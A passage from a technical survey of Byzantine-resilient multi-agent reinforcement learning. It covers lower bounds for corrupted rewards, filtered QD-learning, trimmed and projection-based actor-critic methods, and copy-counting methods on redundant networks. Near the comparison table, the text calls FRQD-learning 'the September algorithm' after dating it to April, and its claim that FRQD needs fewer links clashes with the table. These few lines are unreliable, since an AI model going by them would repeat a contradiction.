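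The theorem about the estimator requires the number of groups to be at least $12\varepsilon$ times the number of retained samples, with at least four retained samples per group. Together these conditions limit $\varepsilon$ to 1/48, or about two per cent, although the model allows any value below one-half. Even with no corruption, the theorem applies only once there are about two million rewards, assuming a mixing time of ten steps and a permitted failure probability of one per cent. The method may well work with far fewer, but Maity and Mitra's simulations are small and use synthetic data, so there is little evidence either way.

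### The part of the error that nobody can remove

Maity and Mitra also prove a lower bound. Whatever method the learner uses and however many samples it has, there is a task and an attack for which its estimate is off by at least

$$\tilde c\,\frac{\rho\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}$$

with probability at least one-half, where $\tilde c$ is a fixed constant. This holds even when the samples are independent and every state has its own estimate, which is an easier problem than the one Robust-TD solves.

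The proof constructs two tasks whose value functions differ by about this amount but whose data look the same once the adversary has interfered. In a simple example, both tasks have one state and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In the first task, the true reward is always 0, and the adversary reports 10 whenever it can. In the second, the true reward is 10 about once in a hundred steps and otherwise 0, and the adversary reports 0 whenever it can. Either way, the learner sees a reward of 10 in one per cent of steps. The variance is at most 1 in both tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 0 in the first task and about 10 in the second, so any estimate is off by about 5 or more in at least one of them.

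Because the unavoidable error scales with the square root of the fraction of false rewards, it falls slowly as sensors improve. Reducing false rewards from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand cuts the error only tenfold. The cause is that rare but genuine large rewards can't be distinguished from false ones.

The squared lower bound grows with $\varepsilon$, $\rho^2$ and $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The second term of Robust-TD's guarantee grows the same way when the noise determines $\sigma_1$, so no algorithm can improve on its dependence on these quantities. The guarantee also contains $1/\omega^2$, so it gets worse when some states are rarely visited. Maity and Mitra find this plausible because the learner has little true data from those states to offset the false data, but they have no lower bound to confirm it.

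This unavoidable error adds to the one in a team with private rewards. Byzantine agents can exploit differences between honest agents even when rewards have no noise, while an attacker who falsifies rewards can exploit noise even when there is only one learner. A team that faces both problems could have each agent compute its increments as in Robust-TD and then combine parameters as in Byrd-TD(λ), but neither method's proof covers this combination.

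*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) addresses the harder problem of finding the best policy from corrupted rewards. According to the paper, the most important limitation of the earlier guarantees is that bounds on the reward means and variances must be known in advance. The paper also explains that the proof for evaluation could not be reused directly because the equation for a fixed policy is linear in the values, whereas a learner looking for the best action takes a maximum over its estimates, which makes the equation nonlinear.

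## Learning a policy when each agent sees only its own reward

A team looking for the best policy has to compare actions, so an error in the values can change what it does. Two families of algorithms learn policies in the private-reward setting. In Q-learning, agents estimate the Q-value of every action in every state and prefer the action with the highest Q-value. In actor-critic learning, they improve a policy gradually with the help of a critic. Researchers have made both resilient by filtering messages, but both then lose exact convergence.

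### Q-learning by consensus

*QD-Learning* (Kar, Moura and Poor, 2012) adapts Q-learning to a team without a server. In one example, a building has a thermostat and many temperature sensors. Each sensor is an agent, and its cost is the squared difference between the temperature it measures and the desired one. A remote controller sets the heating, and all agents see the building's state and the controller's actions. The agents look for the policy with the lowest average cost.

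Each agent $i$ keeps a table of Q-values. Suppose the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the building moves to state $s'$. With rewards in place of costs, the agent then changes one entry of its table:

$$Q^i(s,a) \leftarrow Q^i(s,a) - w_k\sum_{j\in N_i}\big(Q^i(s,a)-Q^j(s,a)\big) + \eta_k\Big(r^i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^i(s',a')-Q^i(s,a)\Big).$$

The first correction moves the entry towards the values held by the agent's neighbours $N_i$. The second is the usual Q-learning correction towards the agent's own reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Here $k$ is the number of times the team has visited this state and action.

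The two step sizes shrink as $\eta_k \propto 1/k^{\tau_1}$ and $w_k \propto 1/k^{\tau_2}$, with $1/2 < \tau_1 \le 1$ and $0 < \tau_2 < \tau_1$. The noise in the rewards eventually averages out because $\tau_1$ is above 1/2. Keeping both exponents at or below 1 prevents the corrections from fading so fast that the agents get stuck near their starting values. Consensus eventually outweighs private rewards because $\tau_2$ is smaller than $\tau_1$. Any positive $\tau_2$ below $\tau_1$ works if rewards are bounded. If rewards are occasionally huge, the exponents must be further apart, and the required gap can be as large as about 1/2.

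A two-agent example shows why consensus has to win. There is one state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Action 1 gives agent 1 a reward of 10 and agent 2 nothing, and action 2 does the reverse. The average reward is 5 whatever the controller does, so the team's true value is 50. Alone, however, each agent would estimate a value of 100, because it would count on its favourite action every time. If the agents communicate but keep both step sizes constant, they settle on a value that depends on the ratio of the two:

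| Consensus step size divided by learning step size | Value each agent estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 (no communication) | 100 |
| 1 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 52.4 |
| 100 | 50.2 |

The bias comes from the maximum in the update. Each agent takes the maximum over its own table, so while the agents disagree, the two maxima assume different actions. In policy evaluation no agent chooses an action, so disagreement does not cause this bias.

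Kar and colleagues prove that if the ratio grows without limit, every agent's table converges with probability one to the optimal Q-values for the average reward. This holds even if links fail at random, provided that the network is connected on average and the team keeps trying every action in every state. The proof also assumes that every agent is honest.

### What exactness costs

In *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning*, Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021) prove that one agent that never changes its Q-values makes every other agent's Q-values converge to its own. They also show that one lying agent can steer any algorithm that always finds the exact optimum when all agents are honest, so repairing QD-learning alone would not be enough.

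Suppose one agent in a team of ten lies about its reward because it wants the others to optimise some reward function $f$. It behaves exactly as an honest agent would if its own reward were $10f$ minus the sum of the other nine agents' rewards. The average of all ten rewards is then $f$. If the liar's reward were real, the best policy for $f$ would be the correct answer, so the algorithm has to find that policy. The other agents can't detect the lie, because an honest agent with that reward would behave in the same way.

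The argument assumes that the liar knows the other agents' rewards, which the usual Byzantine model allows, and that the rewards have no known range. If all rewards had to fall between 0 and 1 and the team could enforce this, one liar in ten could move the average by at most 0.1. Without such a limit, a team that protects itself against liars will sometimes miss the optimum even when every agent is honest.

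### Filtering Q-values

The resilient algorithm of Xie and colleagues changes only the consensus part of the update. Before an agent uses its neighbours' values for a state and action, it compares them with its own. It drops the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below it. If fewer than F values lie on one side, it drops all the values on that side.

The new filter differs slightly from the trimmed mean. If F = 1 and an agent that holds 2.0 receives 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and a false 50, the trimmed mean drops both 50 and 2.1, while the new filter drops only 50 because no received value is below the agent's own. Agents at the edge of the honest range therefore discard fewer honest values.

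But the filter makes some links one-way, since agent A may drop B's value while B keeps A's, and these links can change at every step. Kar and colleagues' proof relies on two-way links, so it does not apply. Xie and colleagues first extend QD-learning to one-way links that change over time, with a constant $w$ and a shrinking $\eta_k$, and then treat the filtered network as a special case. Each honest agent may have up to F Byzantine neighbours, and the network must be (2F+1)-robust.

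Xie and colleagues keep the remote controller and assume it can be trusted. Byzantine agents can lie about Q-values but cannot act, a restriction they justify by saying that adversaries' actions would be hard to predict. This is reasonable for sensors in a building, but a team of robots that choose their own movements would need a different algorithm.

### How large the remaining error is

The main theorem limits the final error. Let $Q^i_*$ be the optimal Q-values if only agent $i$'s reward counted, and let $R$ be the largest difference between two honest agents' $Q^i_*$ for the same state and action. By this theorem, all honest agents' estimates end up within $R$ of the optimal Q-values for the honest agents' average reward, and between the smallest and largest of the individual values $Q^i_*$. If the Q-values of different actions in each state are at least $2R$ apart, the agents find the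 honest team's best policy.

The first two statements cannot both be true in general. A network of five agents, one of them Byzantine, with links between every pair is a counterexample. Two of the honest agents have the rewards of agent 1 in the earlier example, and the other two have those of agent 2. Their individual Q-values are 100 and 90, so $R$ is 10. The honest team's optimal Q-values are 50, and no estimate can be both within 10 of 50 and between 90 and 100.

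The algorithm satisfies neither statement in this example. If the Byzantine agent always sends very high numbers, the honest agents settle at about 66.7. The proof wrongly limits the difference between two agents' rewards to $1-\gamma$ times the largest difference between their Q-values. In the example that limit is 1, but the rewards differ by 10. Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2023), in *Communication-Efficient and Resilient Distributed Q-Learning*, repeat the theorem and include this step of the proof in an appendix.

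A looser bound in both papers does hold. If two honest agents' expected rewards for the same state and action never differ by more than $\Delta$, the final error is at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Once the honest agents agree, they effectively learn from a weighted average of their rewards. The weights may be unfair and may differ between actions, but this average is at most $\Delta$ from the fair average at each step, and the errors of all future steps add up to at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. In the example this bound is 100, which is correct but of little use. The bound is zero if all honest agents have the same expected rewards.

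The condition for finding the best policy also becomes stricter. The Q-values of different actions must now be more than $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ apart. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two Q-values can differ by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the condition can be met only if $\Delta$ is below one half. Even then, it requires one action to be far better than the others in every state.

### A small error that reverses a choice

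A bounded error in the Q-values can change the team's decision. Suppose again that five agents are all linked to each other, one is Byzantine, F is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. There is one state, in which action A gives every honest agent a reward of 1. Action B gives two honest agents 2.4 and the other two nothing, an average of 1.2, so the team should choose B.

The Byzantine agent sends very low values for B. The two agents with a reward of 2.4 drop this false value and keep both honest values below their own. The two agents without a reward drop the false value and one of the two values above their own. The agents without a reward therefore have twice the influence of the others, and the team learns as if B's reward were 0.8. The honest agents agree about A's reward, so nothing the Byzantine agent sends affects it.

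| Action | Correct Q-value | Estimate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| B | 12.0 | 9.8 |

The estimates are wrong by about 15 and 18 per cent, and the order of the two actions has changed. If the team acts on these estimates, it receives 1 per step instead of 1.2, and its true value falls from 12 to 10. An equal error in both estimates would have done no harm, because the choice depends only on the difference between them.

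With longer horizons, smaller relative errors can change which action an agent chooses. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct Q-values are 119.8 and 120. They are ten times as large, but the gap is still 0.2, because picking A once lowers the reward for only one step. Errors that differ by less than 0.2 per cent of the value can now reverse the choice. Lee and Panagou similarly object that most earlier resilient methods guarantee only near-optimal value functions, so agents may fail to learn the optimal policy. Their own exact method is designed for attacks on links.

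### Fewer messages

In the 2021 algorithm, agents exchange values at every step. Xie and colleagues' later version reduces this traffic by having an agent send its Q-value for a state and action only when the value has changed by at least a threshold since the agent last sent it. Until then, its neighbours keep using the old value. The threshold has to shrink to zero faster than the learning step size, so that outdated values do not leave a permanent error. The theorem is otherwise the same.

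The algorithm was tested on a small random task with eight agents, two states, two actions and a 3-robust network. With no attack, the team visited one combination of state and action 658 times in 3,000 steps, but each agent sent its value only 77 times on average, or 11.7 per cent of the visits. When one agent turned Byzantine and sent 1,000 for every Q-value, all the other agents converged to 1,000 if they did not use the filter. With the filter, they agreed on values near the honest team's optimum and sent about 136 messages each for the same combination, 21 per cent of what they would have sent without the threshold.

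The saving depends on the choice of threshold. In the simulation, the threshold starts at four times the learning step size, and the ratio of threshold to step size then shrinks in proportion to the number of visits raised to the power −0.005. This satisfies the theorem, but the ratio takes about $10^{60}$ visits to halve. Using old values did little harm in this task because its costs differ by tens of units. A task with smaller rewards would need a smaller threshold and more messages.

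The rest of the test was easy. A constant 1,000 is so extreme that any trimming rule removes it. The discount factor was 0.1, so errors hardly accumulated over time, whereas at 0.99 the bound $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ is 90 times as large. The task also didn't meet the condition for learning the best policy. The honest agents' costs for one combination ranged from 7 to 99, so even under the original theorem, the actions' Q-values would have to be more than 180 apart, and they were less than 50 apart.

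### Actor-critic learning with a coordinator

Q-learning with tables is impractical for large teams. The six-by-six grid where one adversary misled five agents had about 60 million joint states and 3,125 joint actions, so every agent would need a table of about 190 billion entries. An actor-critic method replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer parameters, and each agent chooses its own actions.

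In 2020, Lin and colleagues published a resilient actor-critic algorithm with linear critics that relies on a coordinator. As Figura and colleagues describe it, the coordinator receives parameter vectors from all agents and returns the trimmed mean of each parameter. Every honest agent gets the same result, which avoids a problem with decentralised trimming, where agents filter separately and their parameters can diverge. But the coordinator is a central server, which a decentralised method is meant to do without.

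Figura and colleagues removed the coordinator in 2021, and Ye and colleagues published a journal version in 2024. Both versions start from the loop of Zhang and colleagues, in which the actors use the model of the team's average reward as well as the critic. A false reward model can therefore cause bad policy updates even when the critic is correct.

### Why trimming parameters distorts predictions

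Figura and colleagues show with a small example that trimming each parameter separately, the obvious way to protect both models, can produce predictions outside the range of all honest agents' rewards.

Three honest agents and one Byzantine agent are linked to each other. The two states, 0 and 1, are equally likely. Honest agent $i$ receives a reward of $i$ in state 0 and $i-4$ in state 1. The agents model the reward as an intercept plus a slope times the state, so the correct team model has intercept 2 and slope −4. The Byzantine agent always sends an intercept of 5 and a slope of −10. In the simulation, the estimated reward for state 0 rises above 3, although no honest agent receives more than 3.

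Trimming removes the false intercept of 5, but it also removes the lowest honest intercept, so the honest agents update the intercept as if their average reward in both states were half a point higher. The false slope of −10 is at the low end, so trimming also removes the highest honest slope, and the agents update the slope as if the average were half a point lower. No single reward function fits both updates. With small step sizes, the parameters settle around an intercept of 3.5 and a slope of −6. The team then predicts 3.5 in state 0, where the true average is 2, and −2.5 in state 1, where the true average is −2.

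The trimmed mean kept each parameter within the range of the honest agents' values at every step. But in their next local updates, the agents fit the intercept to the distorted slope and the slope to the distorted intercept, which moved the honest values. An attacker with many parameters can push some up and others down to find the combination that does the most damage.

### Projecting messages onto the features

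The remedy of Figura and colleagues is to reduce each message to one number before trimming. It works because all agents use the same features and see the same state and joint action. An honest agent's local update can only move its parameters along the current feature vector $f$, by an amount that depends on its prediction error. From the parameters $\tilde\lambda^j$ that neighbour $j$ sends, agent $i$ can therefore estimate that error:

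$$\epsilon^{ij} = \frac{f^\top(\tilde\lambda^j-\lambda^i)}{\eta\,\lVert f\rVert^2}.$$

The agent trims these numbers, averages the rest to get $\epsilon^i$, and updates its reward model by $\lambda^i \leftarrow \lambda^i+\eta\,\epsilon^i f$. It updates the critic the same way, using the critic's features and TD errors. The estimate is exact if both agents started the step with the same parameters.

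Suppose the honest agents in the example all hold the correct parameters, (2, −4), and the state is 1, so $f$ is (1, 1). The step size is 0.05, and the honest agents' prediction errors are −1, 0 and 1. The false message (5, −10) projects to −30, and the agents drop it. If the Byzantine agent sends (102, −104) instead, the changes of +100 and −100 cancel, and the message projects to zero. The attacker can still falsify the projection, but that is only one number per message.

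Under this formula, an agent's new prediction for the current state and action is the trimmed mean of the predictions implied by its neighbours' messages. Because the agents trim predictions instead of parameters, the new prediction lies between those of honest agents. However, each step brings the agents' parameters closer along only one direction, and differences in other directions remain until the team visits states with different features. Figura and colleagues describe the updates as more conservative than those of ordinary consensus.

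In a neural network, the hidden layers compute the features, so the agents no longer share features automatically. The deep version of the method trims the hidden layers parameter by parameter and uses projection only in the output layer, so the weakness of separate trimming returns in the hidden layers. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and trimming would then mix units that compute different features. The convergence proofs cover only the linear algorithms, while the experiments test the deep one, so good experimental results neither confirm the theorem nor are explained by it.

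In *Resilient Multi agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft medoid Based Aggregation*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues address attacks in which an adversary changes the parameters that one agent shares in order to harm another. A medoid is the message with the smallest total distance to all the others. Because it is a complete message, its parameters fit together, unlike those produced by trimming each parameter separately. A soft medoid is a weighted average that gives more weight to messages close to the others. When rewards are private, the medoid has the same disadvantage as Krum, because it keeps one agent's message and discards the rest.

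### What convergence to a bounded value means

Figura and colleagues prove convergence for the linear resilient algorithm, assuming at most F Byzantine agents in each honest agent's neighbourhood and a (2F+1)-robust network. With probability one, the honest agents' critics and reward models converge to bounded values on which the agents agree, and their policies converge to a bounded neighbourhood of a local maximum of the honest agents' average return. The policy result also assumes that the Byzantine agents' policies eventually stop changing.

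Keeping estimates bounded improves on plain averaging, which lets a single agent move the others' parameters arbitrarily far, but a bounded estimate can still be badly wrong. Boundedness is even less informative for the policy, because the analysis confines each actor's parameters to a fixed box, as proofs of this kind often do. Every possible policy is therefore within a bounded distance of every local maximum. The result is informative only if the neighbourhood is much smaller than the box, which depends on how accurate the critic and the reward model are.

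The ambiguity in the four reports, which no algorithm could resolve, also limits this accuracy. Projection prevents an attacker from exploiting combinations of parameters, but it cannot tell a false prediction error from the true error of an honest agent with an unusual reward.

### Adversaries that keep changing their behaviour

The assumption about the Byzantine agents' policies is needed because these agents also act in the environment, so their actions affect the honest agents' return. If a Byzantine agent keeps changing its policy, the return that the honest agents try to maximise keeps changing too, and may have no fixed local maximum for them to approach.

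The critic has a related problem. Its correct parameters depend on how often the team visits each state and where each action leads, and both depend on all the agents' policies. The proof treats these policies as almost constant while the critic learns. Honest agents' policies change slowly because their actors use small step sizes, but a Byzantine agent can change its policy at any speed.

Suppose an honest robot has to pass through one of two doors, and a Byzantine robot can block one of them. The honest robot receives a reward of 1 if its door is open and 0 otherwise. If the Byzantine robot always blocks the left door, the honest robot learns to go right and succeeds every time. The theorem covers this case. If the Byzantine robot instead blocks whichever door the honest robot currently prefers, learning pushes the honest robot back towards choosing each door equally often, and it succeeds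 about half the time.

An adversary can let the team look successful before it attacks. Suppose the honest robot chooses the right-hand door with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its policy's only parameter, and follows the exact policy gradient with step size 0.1. The adversary waits until $p$ reaches 99 per cent, then blocks that door and opens the other. The robot needs about 1,080 updates before it chooses the open door half the time, because a policy that almost never tries an action learns about it slowly. During these updates it succeeds only about 5 per cent of the time. If the adversary switches the doors each time the robot reaches 99 per cent success, the robot's long-run success rate is again about one half, but anyone who tests it just before a switch sees 99 per cent. The shrinking step sizes in the convergence proof would make each recovery slower than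 the last.

The assumption is realistic for some Byzantine agents. A robot with a jammed wheel or a fixed faulty program behaves the same way throughout, and a selfish agent that learns with shrinking step sizes may also settle into fixed behaviour. But a saboteur may keep changing its behaviour, and Figura and colleagues' definition of a Byzantine agent allows it to follow any policy. Their theorem on policies therefore holds whatever messages Byzantine agents send, but not for every way they might act.

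A guarantee against a saboteur would need a different goal, such as the best return the honest agents can secure whatever the Byzantine agents do. In the door example, the honest robot can secure a success rate of one half by choosing a door with a coin toss each time, as long as the adversary cannot see the result before it blocks a door.

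## Recovering exact convergence when only the links are attacked

The resilient methods described so far leave an error because an honest agent can never be sure another agent's report is true. In two 2026 papers, Lee and Panagou instead assume that every agent is honest and that the adversary can only alter or drop a limited number of messages in transit. This weaker fault model makes it possible to prove exact convergence.

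Their first algorithm, FRQD-learning (April), is a resilient form of QD-learning. The second, FRAC-MARL (September), is a resilient form of the actor-critic loop of Zhang and colleagues. Both compare copies instead of trimming.

### Counting copies instead of trimming values

In FRAC-MARL, the adversary can corrupt at most F one-way transmissions across the whole network in each time step. Each time step has two rounds of communication, and the limit applies to their combined total.

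1. It acts, observes the new state and its private reward, and updates its policy. It then takes the usual local steps for its critic and its model of the team's reward.
2. It sends the new parameters, labelled with its own name, to all its neighbours.
3. It relays the messages it has just received to all its neighbours.
4. For every other agent, it collects the copies of that agent's message, at most one from each neighbour. If the two agents have a direct link, the direct message counts as a copy.
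5. It finds the version that occurs most often, and accepts it if it occurs at least $\tau$ times.
6. It averages, giving each accepted agent's parameters a weight of $1/n$ and its own parameters the remaining weight.

Suppose a team of ten agents has three hubs, each linked to every other agent, and the other seven agents are linked only to the hubs. This network has 24 links, 3 among the hubs and 21 between the hubs and the other agents, compared with 45 in a complete network. Let $F = 1$ and the threshold $\tau = 2$.

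Agent 7, an ordinary agent, sends the value 2.0. Agent 4 has no link to agent 7 but receives three copies, one through each hub. If the adversary changes the copy from hub 2 to 50, agent 4 holds 2.0 twice and 50 once, and accepts 2.0. The adversary could instead change the value on its way from agent 7 to hub 2. Hub 2, though not faulty, would then relay 50 to everyone, but each receiver would still get two true copies from elsewhere. Whichever transmission the adversary changes, each receiver gets at least two true copies and at most one forged copy.

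Trimming filters messages by size, so a false value that lies among the honest ones gets through. Counting copies works regardless of size, so it rejects a forged 2.1 as well as a forged 50. An honest agent with an unusual reward also keeps its full weight, because enough identical copies of its message arrive.

### Which networks provide enough copies

Let $p_{ij}$ be the number of routes of at most two links between agents $i$ and $j$. It equals the number of neighbours they have in common, plus one if they have a direct link. No two of these routes share a relay. The r-2-hop graph of a network joins two agents if $p_{ij} \ge r$, whether or not they have a direct link.

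A network is (r, r′)-redundant, for $r > r' \ge 0$, if it meets two conditions:

- its r-2-hop graph is connected;
- any two agents that this graph does not join have $p_{ij} \le r'$.

FRAC-MARL sets the threshold to $\tau = r - F$, with $r > 2F$, and requires the network to be $(r,\, r-2F-1)$-redundant at every time step, meaning that no pair of agents may have between $r-2F$ and $r-1$ routes. With F = 1 and r = 3, every pair must have either no routes or at least three.

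Pairs in the forbidden range would let the adversary decide who accepts whom. Two agents with two routes between them normally accept each other's values, but if the adversary drops one copy in one direction, only one of them still does. The adversary can also make one agent accept a value from another when they share only a single route and would normally ignore each other. It does this by inserting the true value into a message from a different neighbour, which supplies a second identical copy. The accepted value is correct in both cases, but the exchange is one-sided, so some agents' rewards would count for more than others', as with trimming.

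The ten-agent network passes easily. Two ordinary agents have three routes between them, one through each hub. A hub and an ordinary agent also have three, the direct link and one route through each of the other hubs, and two hubs have nine. The two groups of five from the discussion of r-robustness, where each agent has one link to the other group, fail for F = 1 and r = 3 because agents in different groups have only one or two routes between them.

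### Two counting arguments

Lee and Panagou prove two properties of the filter. The first is that every accepted message is true. A receiver counts at most one copy of an agent's message from each neighbour, so each corrupted transmission can add at most one false copy, and at most F forged copies can be identical. The threshold for acceptance is $r-F$ copies, which is more than F because $r > 2F$, so no forged version can reach it.

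The second property is that acceptance is mutual. If two agents have at least $r$ routes between them, the adversary can spoil at most F copies in either direction. At least $r-F$ true copies arrive, and each agent accepts the other. If they have fewer than $r$ routes, redundancy limits them to $r-2F-1$. Even with F additional copies from the adversary, the total is at most

$$(r-2F-1) + F = r-F-1,$$

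one short of the threshold, and neither agent accepts the other. The pairs that accept each other are thus exactly the pairs that the r-2-hop graph joins, whatever the adversary does.

Given the same random events, a team under an attack within the limit therefore has the same parameters at every step as it would if it ran FRAC-MARL without an attack. The adversary may follow any strategy and change it at any time, whereas the earlier actor-critic result assumes that the Byzantine agents' policies eventually settle.

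The limit on F is also stricter than the arguments require. The ten-agent network carries 96 one-way transmissions per time step, and a message lost to ordinary interference counts as corrupted. If one per cent of transmissions fail at random, more than one fails in about a quarter of all time steps, which exceeds the limit F = 1. But both arguments require only that no receiver has more than F missing or false copies of the same agent's message, so two failures in different parts of the network usually do no harm.

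### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem holds the policies fixed. Mutual acceptance with equal weights makes the consensus step doubly stochastic, so it leaves the team's average parameters unchanged. With a linear critic, the average $\bar v$ then follows

$$\bar v_{t+1} = \bar v_t + \eta_t\,\big(\bar r_{t+1} + \gamma\,\varphi(s_{t+1})^\top \bar v_t - \varphi(s_t)^\top \bar v_t\big)\,\varphi(s_t),$$

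where $\bar r_{t+1}$ is the average of all the agents' rewards. This is the TD update of a single learner that receives the team's average reward, although no agent ever sees that reward. Because the r-2-hop graph is connected and the step sizes shrink, the differences between the agents go to zero. All critics therefore converge with probability one to the solution that TD learning would find for the average reward, and the reward models converge to the best linear fit to it. Trimming could not achieve this because it turned part of the agents' disagreement into a shift of their average at every step.

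Besides the usual assumptions for linear TD learning, the theorem requires that the network not depend on the agents' experience. This could be a problem for robots with short-range radios, since their positions determine their links. The requirement is met if every agent accepts every other throughout, because the weights then never change.

The second theorem lets the policies learn, more slowly than the critics. Each agent's policy parameters converge with probability one to a locally stable equilibrium of

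$$\dot\theta^i = \hat\Psi^i\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\theta\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i_{\theta^i}(a^i\mid s)\big]\Big].$$

Here $\delta_\theta$ is the TD error computed with the limiting critic and reward model, and $\hat\Psi^i$ keeps the parameters inside a fixed box. At such an equilibrium, the expected policy update is zero, except for any component that would push the parameters out of the box, and small disturbances die out. Learning without an attack has the same equilibria.

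"Exact" therefore means that the attack adds no error, not that the team finds the best policy. There may be several equilibria, and chance determines which one the team reaches. A linear critic also has approximation error, so the expected update may differ from the true policy gradient. Zhang and colleagues call convergence to such a stationary point the best one can hope for from an actor-critic algorithm with general linear models, even with a single agent.

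FRQD-learning has the stronger guarantee here. It keeps a separate Q-value for every state and action, which avoids approximation error, and every agent's table converges with probability one to the optimal Q-values for the average cost. However, the table grows too large for most teams.

### Two meanings of F

In FRQD-learning, agents exchange and relay their Q-values for the current state and action, and use the accepted values in the ordinary QD-learning update. The adversary can corrupt up to F links per round and falsify messages in both directions on each of them.

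After the first round, up to $2F$ agents may therefore hold and relay a false value under the same agent's name. Corruption in the second round can add another $F$ false copies, for a total of $3F$, so the algorithm accepts a value only if it occurs at least $3F+1$ times. To guarantee that many true copies after $3F$ losses, each pair of agents must have either at least $6F+1$ routes between them or none.

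| | FRQD-learning | FRAC-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| F limits | corrupted links in each round, both directions | corrupted one-way transmissions in both rounds together |
| False copies of one agent's message at one receiver | up to 3F | up to F |
| Copies needed for acceptance | $3F+1$ | $r-F$, which is $F+1$ for the smallest $r$ |
| Required network | $(6F+1,\,0)$-redundant | $(r,\,r-2F-1)$-redundant, $r > 2F$ |
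| Links for ten agents in the hub design, F = 1 | 42 | 24 |
| Proven limit | optimal Q-values | attack-free critic, locally stable policy |

FRQD-learning, the September algorithm, seems to need far fewer links largely because its F = 1 stands for a weaker attack. An adversary that falsifies both directions of one link in both rounds corrupts four transmissions. FRQD-learning tolerates this with F = 1 and seven routes per pair of agents, whereas FRAC-MARL would need F = 4 and nine routes. With ten agents in the hub design, FRAC-MARL would therefore need a complete network of 45 links, compared with 42 links for FRQD-learning. A designer should first decide which attacks the system must survive, then translate them into each paper's F.

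### Checking a network and avoiding hubs

A computer can check redundancy quickly. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of agents that have a link and a 0 for every other pair. The entries of

$$A^2 + A$$

outside the diagonal are the route counts $p_{ij}$. The designer checks that no count lies between $r'+1$ and $r-1$, then runs a simple search to see whether the pairs with at least $r$ routes connect the whole team. The matrix multiplication takes the most time, about $n^3$ operations, or a billion for 1,000 agents. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, whereas no efficient method is known for checking r-robustness in general.

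Lee and Panagou also give a construction that always works: make $r$ agents hubs, with links to everyone, and link every other agent to all the hubs. The number of links is

$$\frac{r(r-1)}{2} + r(n-r),$$

which for r = 3 and 100 agents is 294, compared with 4,950 in a complete network. They prove that this network is also r-robust if $n \ge 2r-1$, though they leave open how redundancy and robustness are related in general.

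The construction gives up some of the benefits of decentralisation, because every message between two ordinary agents passes through the hubs, which must relay everyone's parameters to everyone else. In the ten-agent network, if two of the three hubs fail, ordinary agents receive only one copy of each message and accept nothing. The hubs act much like three copies of a central server, although rewards stay private because the hubs see only parameters.

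In this network, every agent accepts the values sent by the other nine and gives each of the ten values, including its own, a weight of 1/10. All ten agents therefore hold the same critic after each consensus step, as if a server had averaged their parameters and sent back the result.

Dense cores are common in networks built for resilience. According to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), the sparsest networks with the greatest possible r-robustness also contain a fully linked group, and removing any link reduces their robustness.

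But a network can have redundancy without hubs. If the two groups of five have three cross-links per agent instead of one, every pair of agents has at least five routes between them, which is enough for F = 2. This design has 35 links, the same as the hub design for F = 2, but every agent has seven links. In the hub design, five agents have nine links each and the other five have five each.

Larger teams can form a chain of groups of $r$ agents, with each agent linked to everyone in its own group and in the groups next to it. Agents up to two groups apart have at least $r$ routes between them, and agents farther apart have none, so the chain is (r, 0)-redundant. With r = 3, no agent needs more than eight links, however long the chain is. Thirty agents need 111 links in this design and 84 with hubs. Information takes several steps to travel along the chain, so the agents reach agreement more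 slowly, but the theorems still apply.

### The experiments

The April paper tested FRQD-learning on an assignment problem. Ten robots had to complete six tasks in order, with a pair working on each task. The chance of success at each attempt depended on the task and the pair. Costs were random numbers between 0 and 50, and only robots in the chosen pair incurred them. The network had seven hubs and F was 1. In each round, the adversary picked a link at random and inserted values of 10,000.

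| Task | Best pair without an attack | Trimming under attack | FRQD-learning under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 9 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 4, 7 | 4, 7 | 4, 7 |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 6 | 1, 4 |
| 5 | 1, 5 | 2, 9 | 1, 5 |
| 6 | 3, 4 | 1, 9 | 3, 4 |

FRQD-learning found the best pair for every task, while the trimmed Q-learning of Xie and colleagues missed it for four of the six. Such errors are expected from trimming, but the attack may not be their main cause. Only the chosen robots incur a cost, so their cost estimates differ from everyone else's, and trimming tends to discard them even when all messages are true. Running the trimming method without an attack would have separated this effect from that of the attack.

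In the September experiment, ten simulated robots had to form a circle around a landmark. At each step the program spaced ten goals evenly on the circle and assigned one to each robot to minimise the total distance. A robot's reward was minus the distance to its goal, cut off at 2. Lee and Panagou trained each method for 10,000 episodes of 35 steps, using five random seeds for both F = 1 and F = 2. The network had $2F+1$ hubs, redrawn at random every 20 episodes.

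The adversary picked F random links of agent 1 and added a positive offset to the parameters sent over them. The offset grew with the average size of the parameters but never exceeded 1, which made the false messages less conspicuous than a constant 10,000. Under this attack, FRAC-MARL reached the same reward level as the undefended actor-critic loop did without an attack. The undefended loop, a trimmed-mean method and a projection-based method all settled at visibly lower rewards when attacked.

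The published comparison favours FRAC-MARL because it includes no runs with a lying agent, although Ye, Figura and colleagues designed the projection method for the harder problem of Byzantine agents.

The network also limits the trimming methods, because an ordinary agent has $2F+1$ neighbours and trimming removes $2F$ of their values in each coordinate, leaving only one. FRAC-MARL obtains the messages of all nine other agents through the relays. A test on a denser network, or one that let the trimming methods use relayed messages too, would show more clearly how much the redundancy filter contributes. Changing the hubs does not make the task harder for FRAC-MARL either, since every agent accepts every other agent's message whichever agents are hubs.

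### Why the neural-network result lies outside the proof

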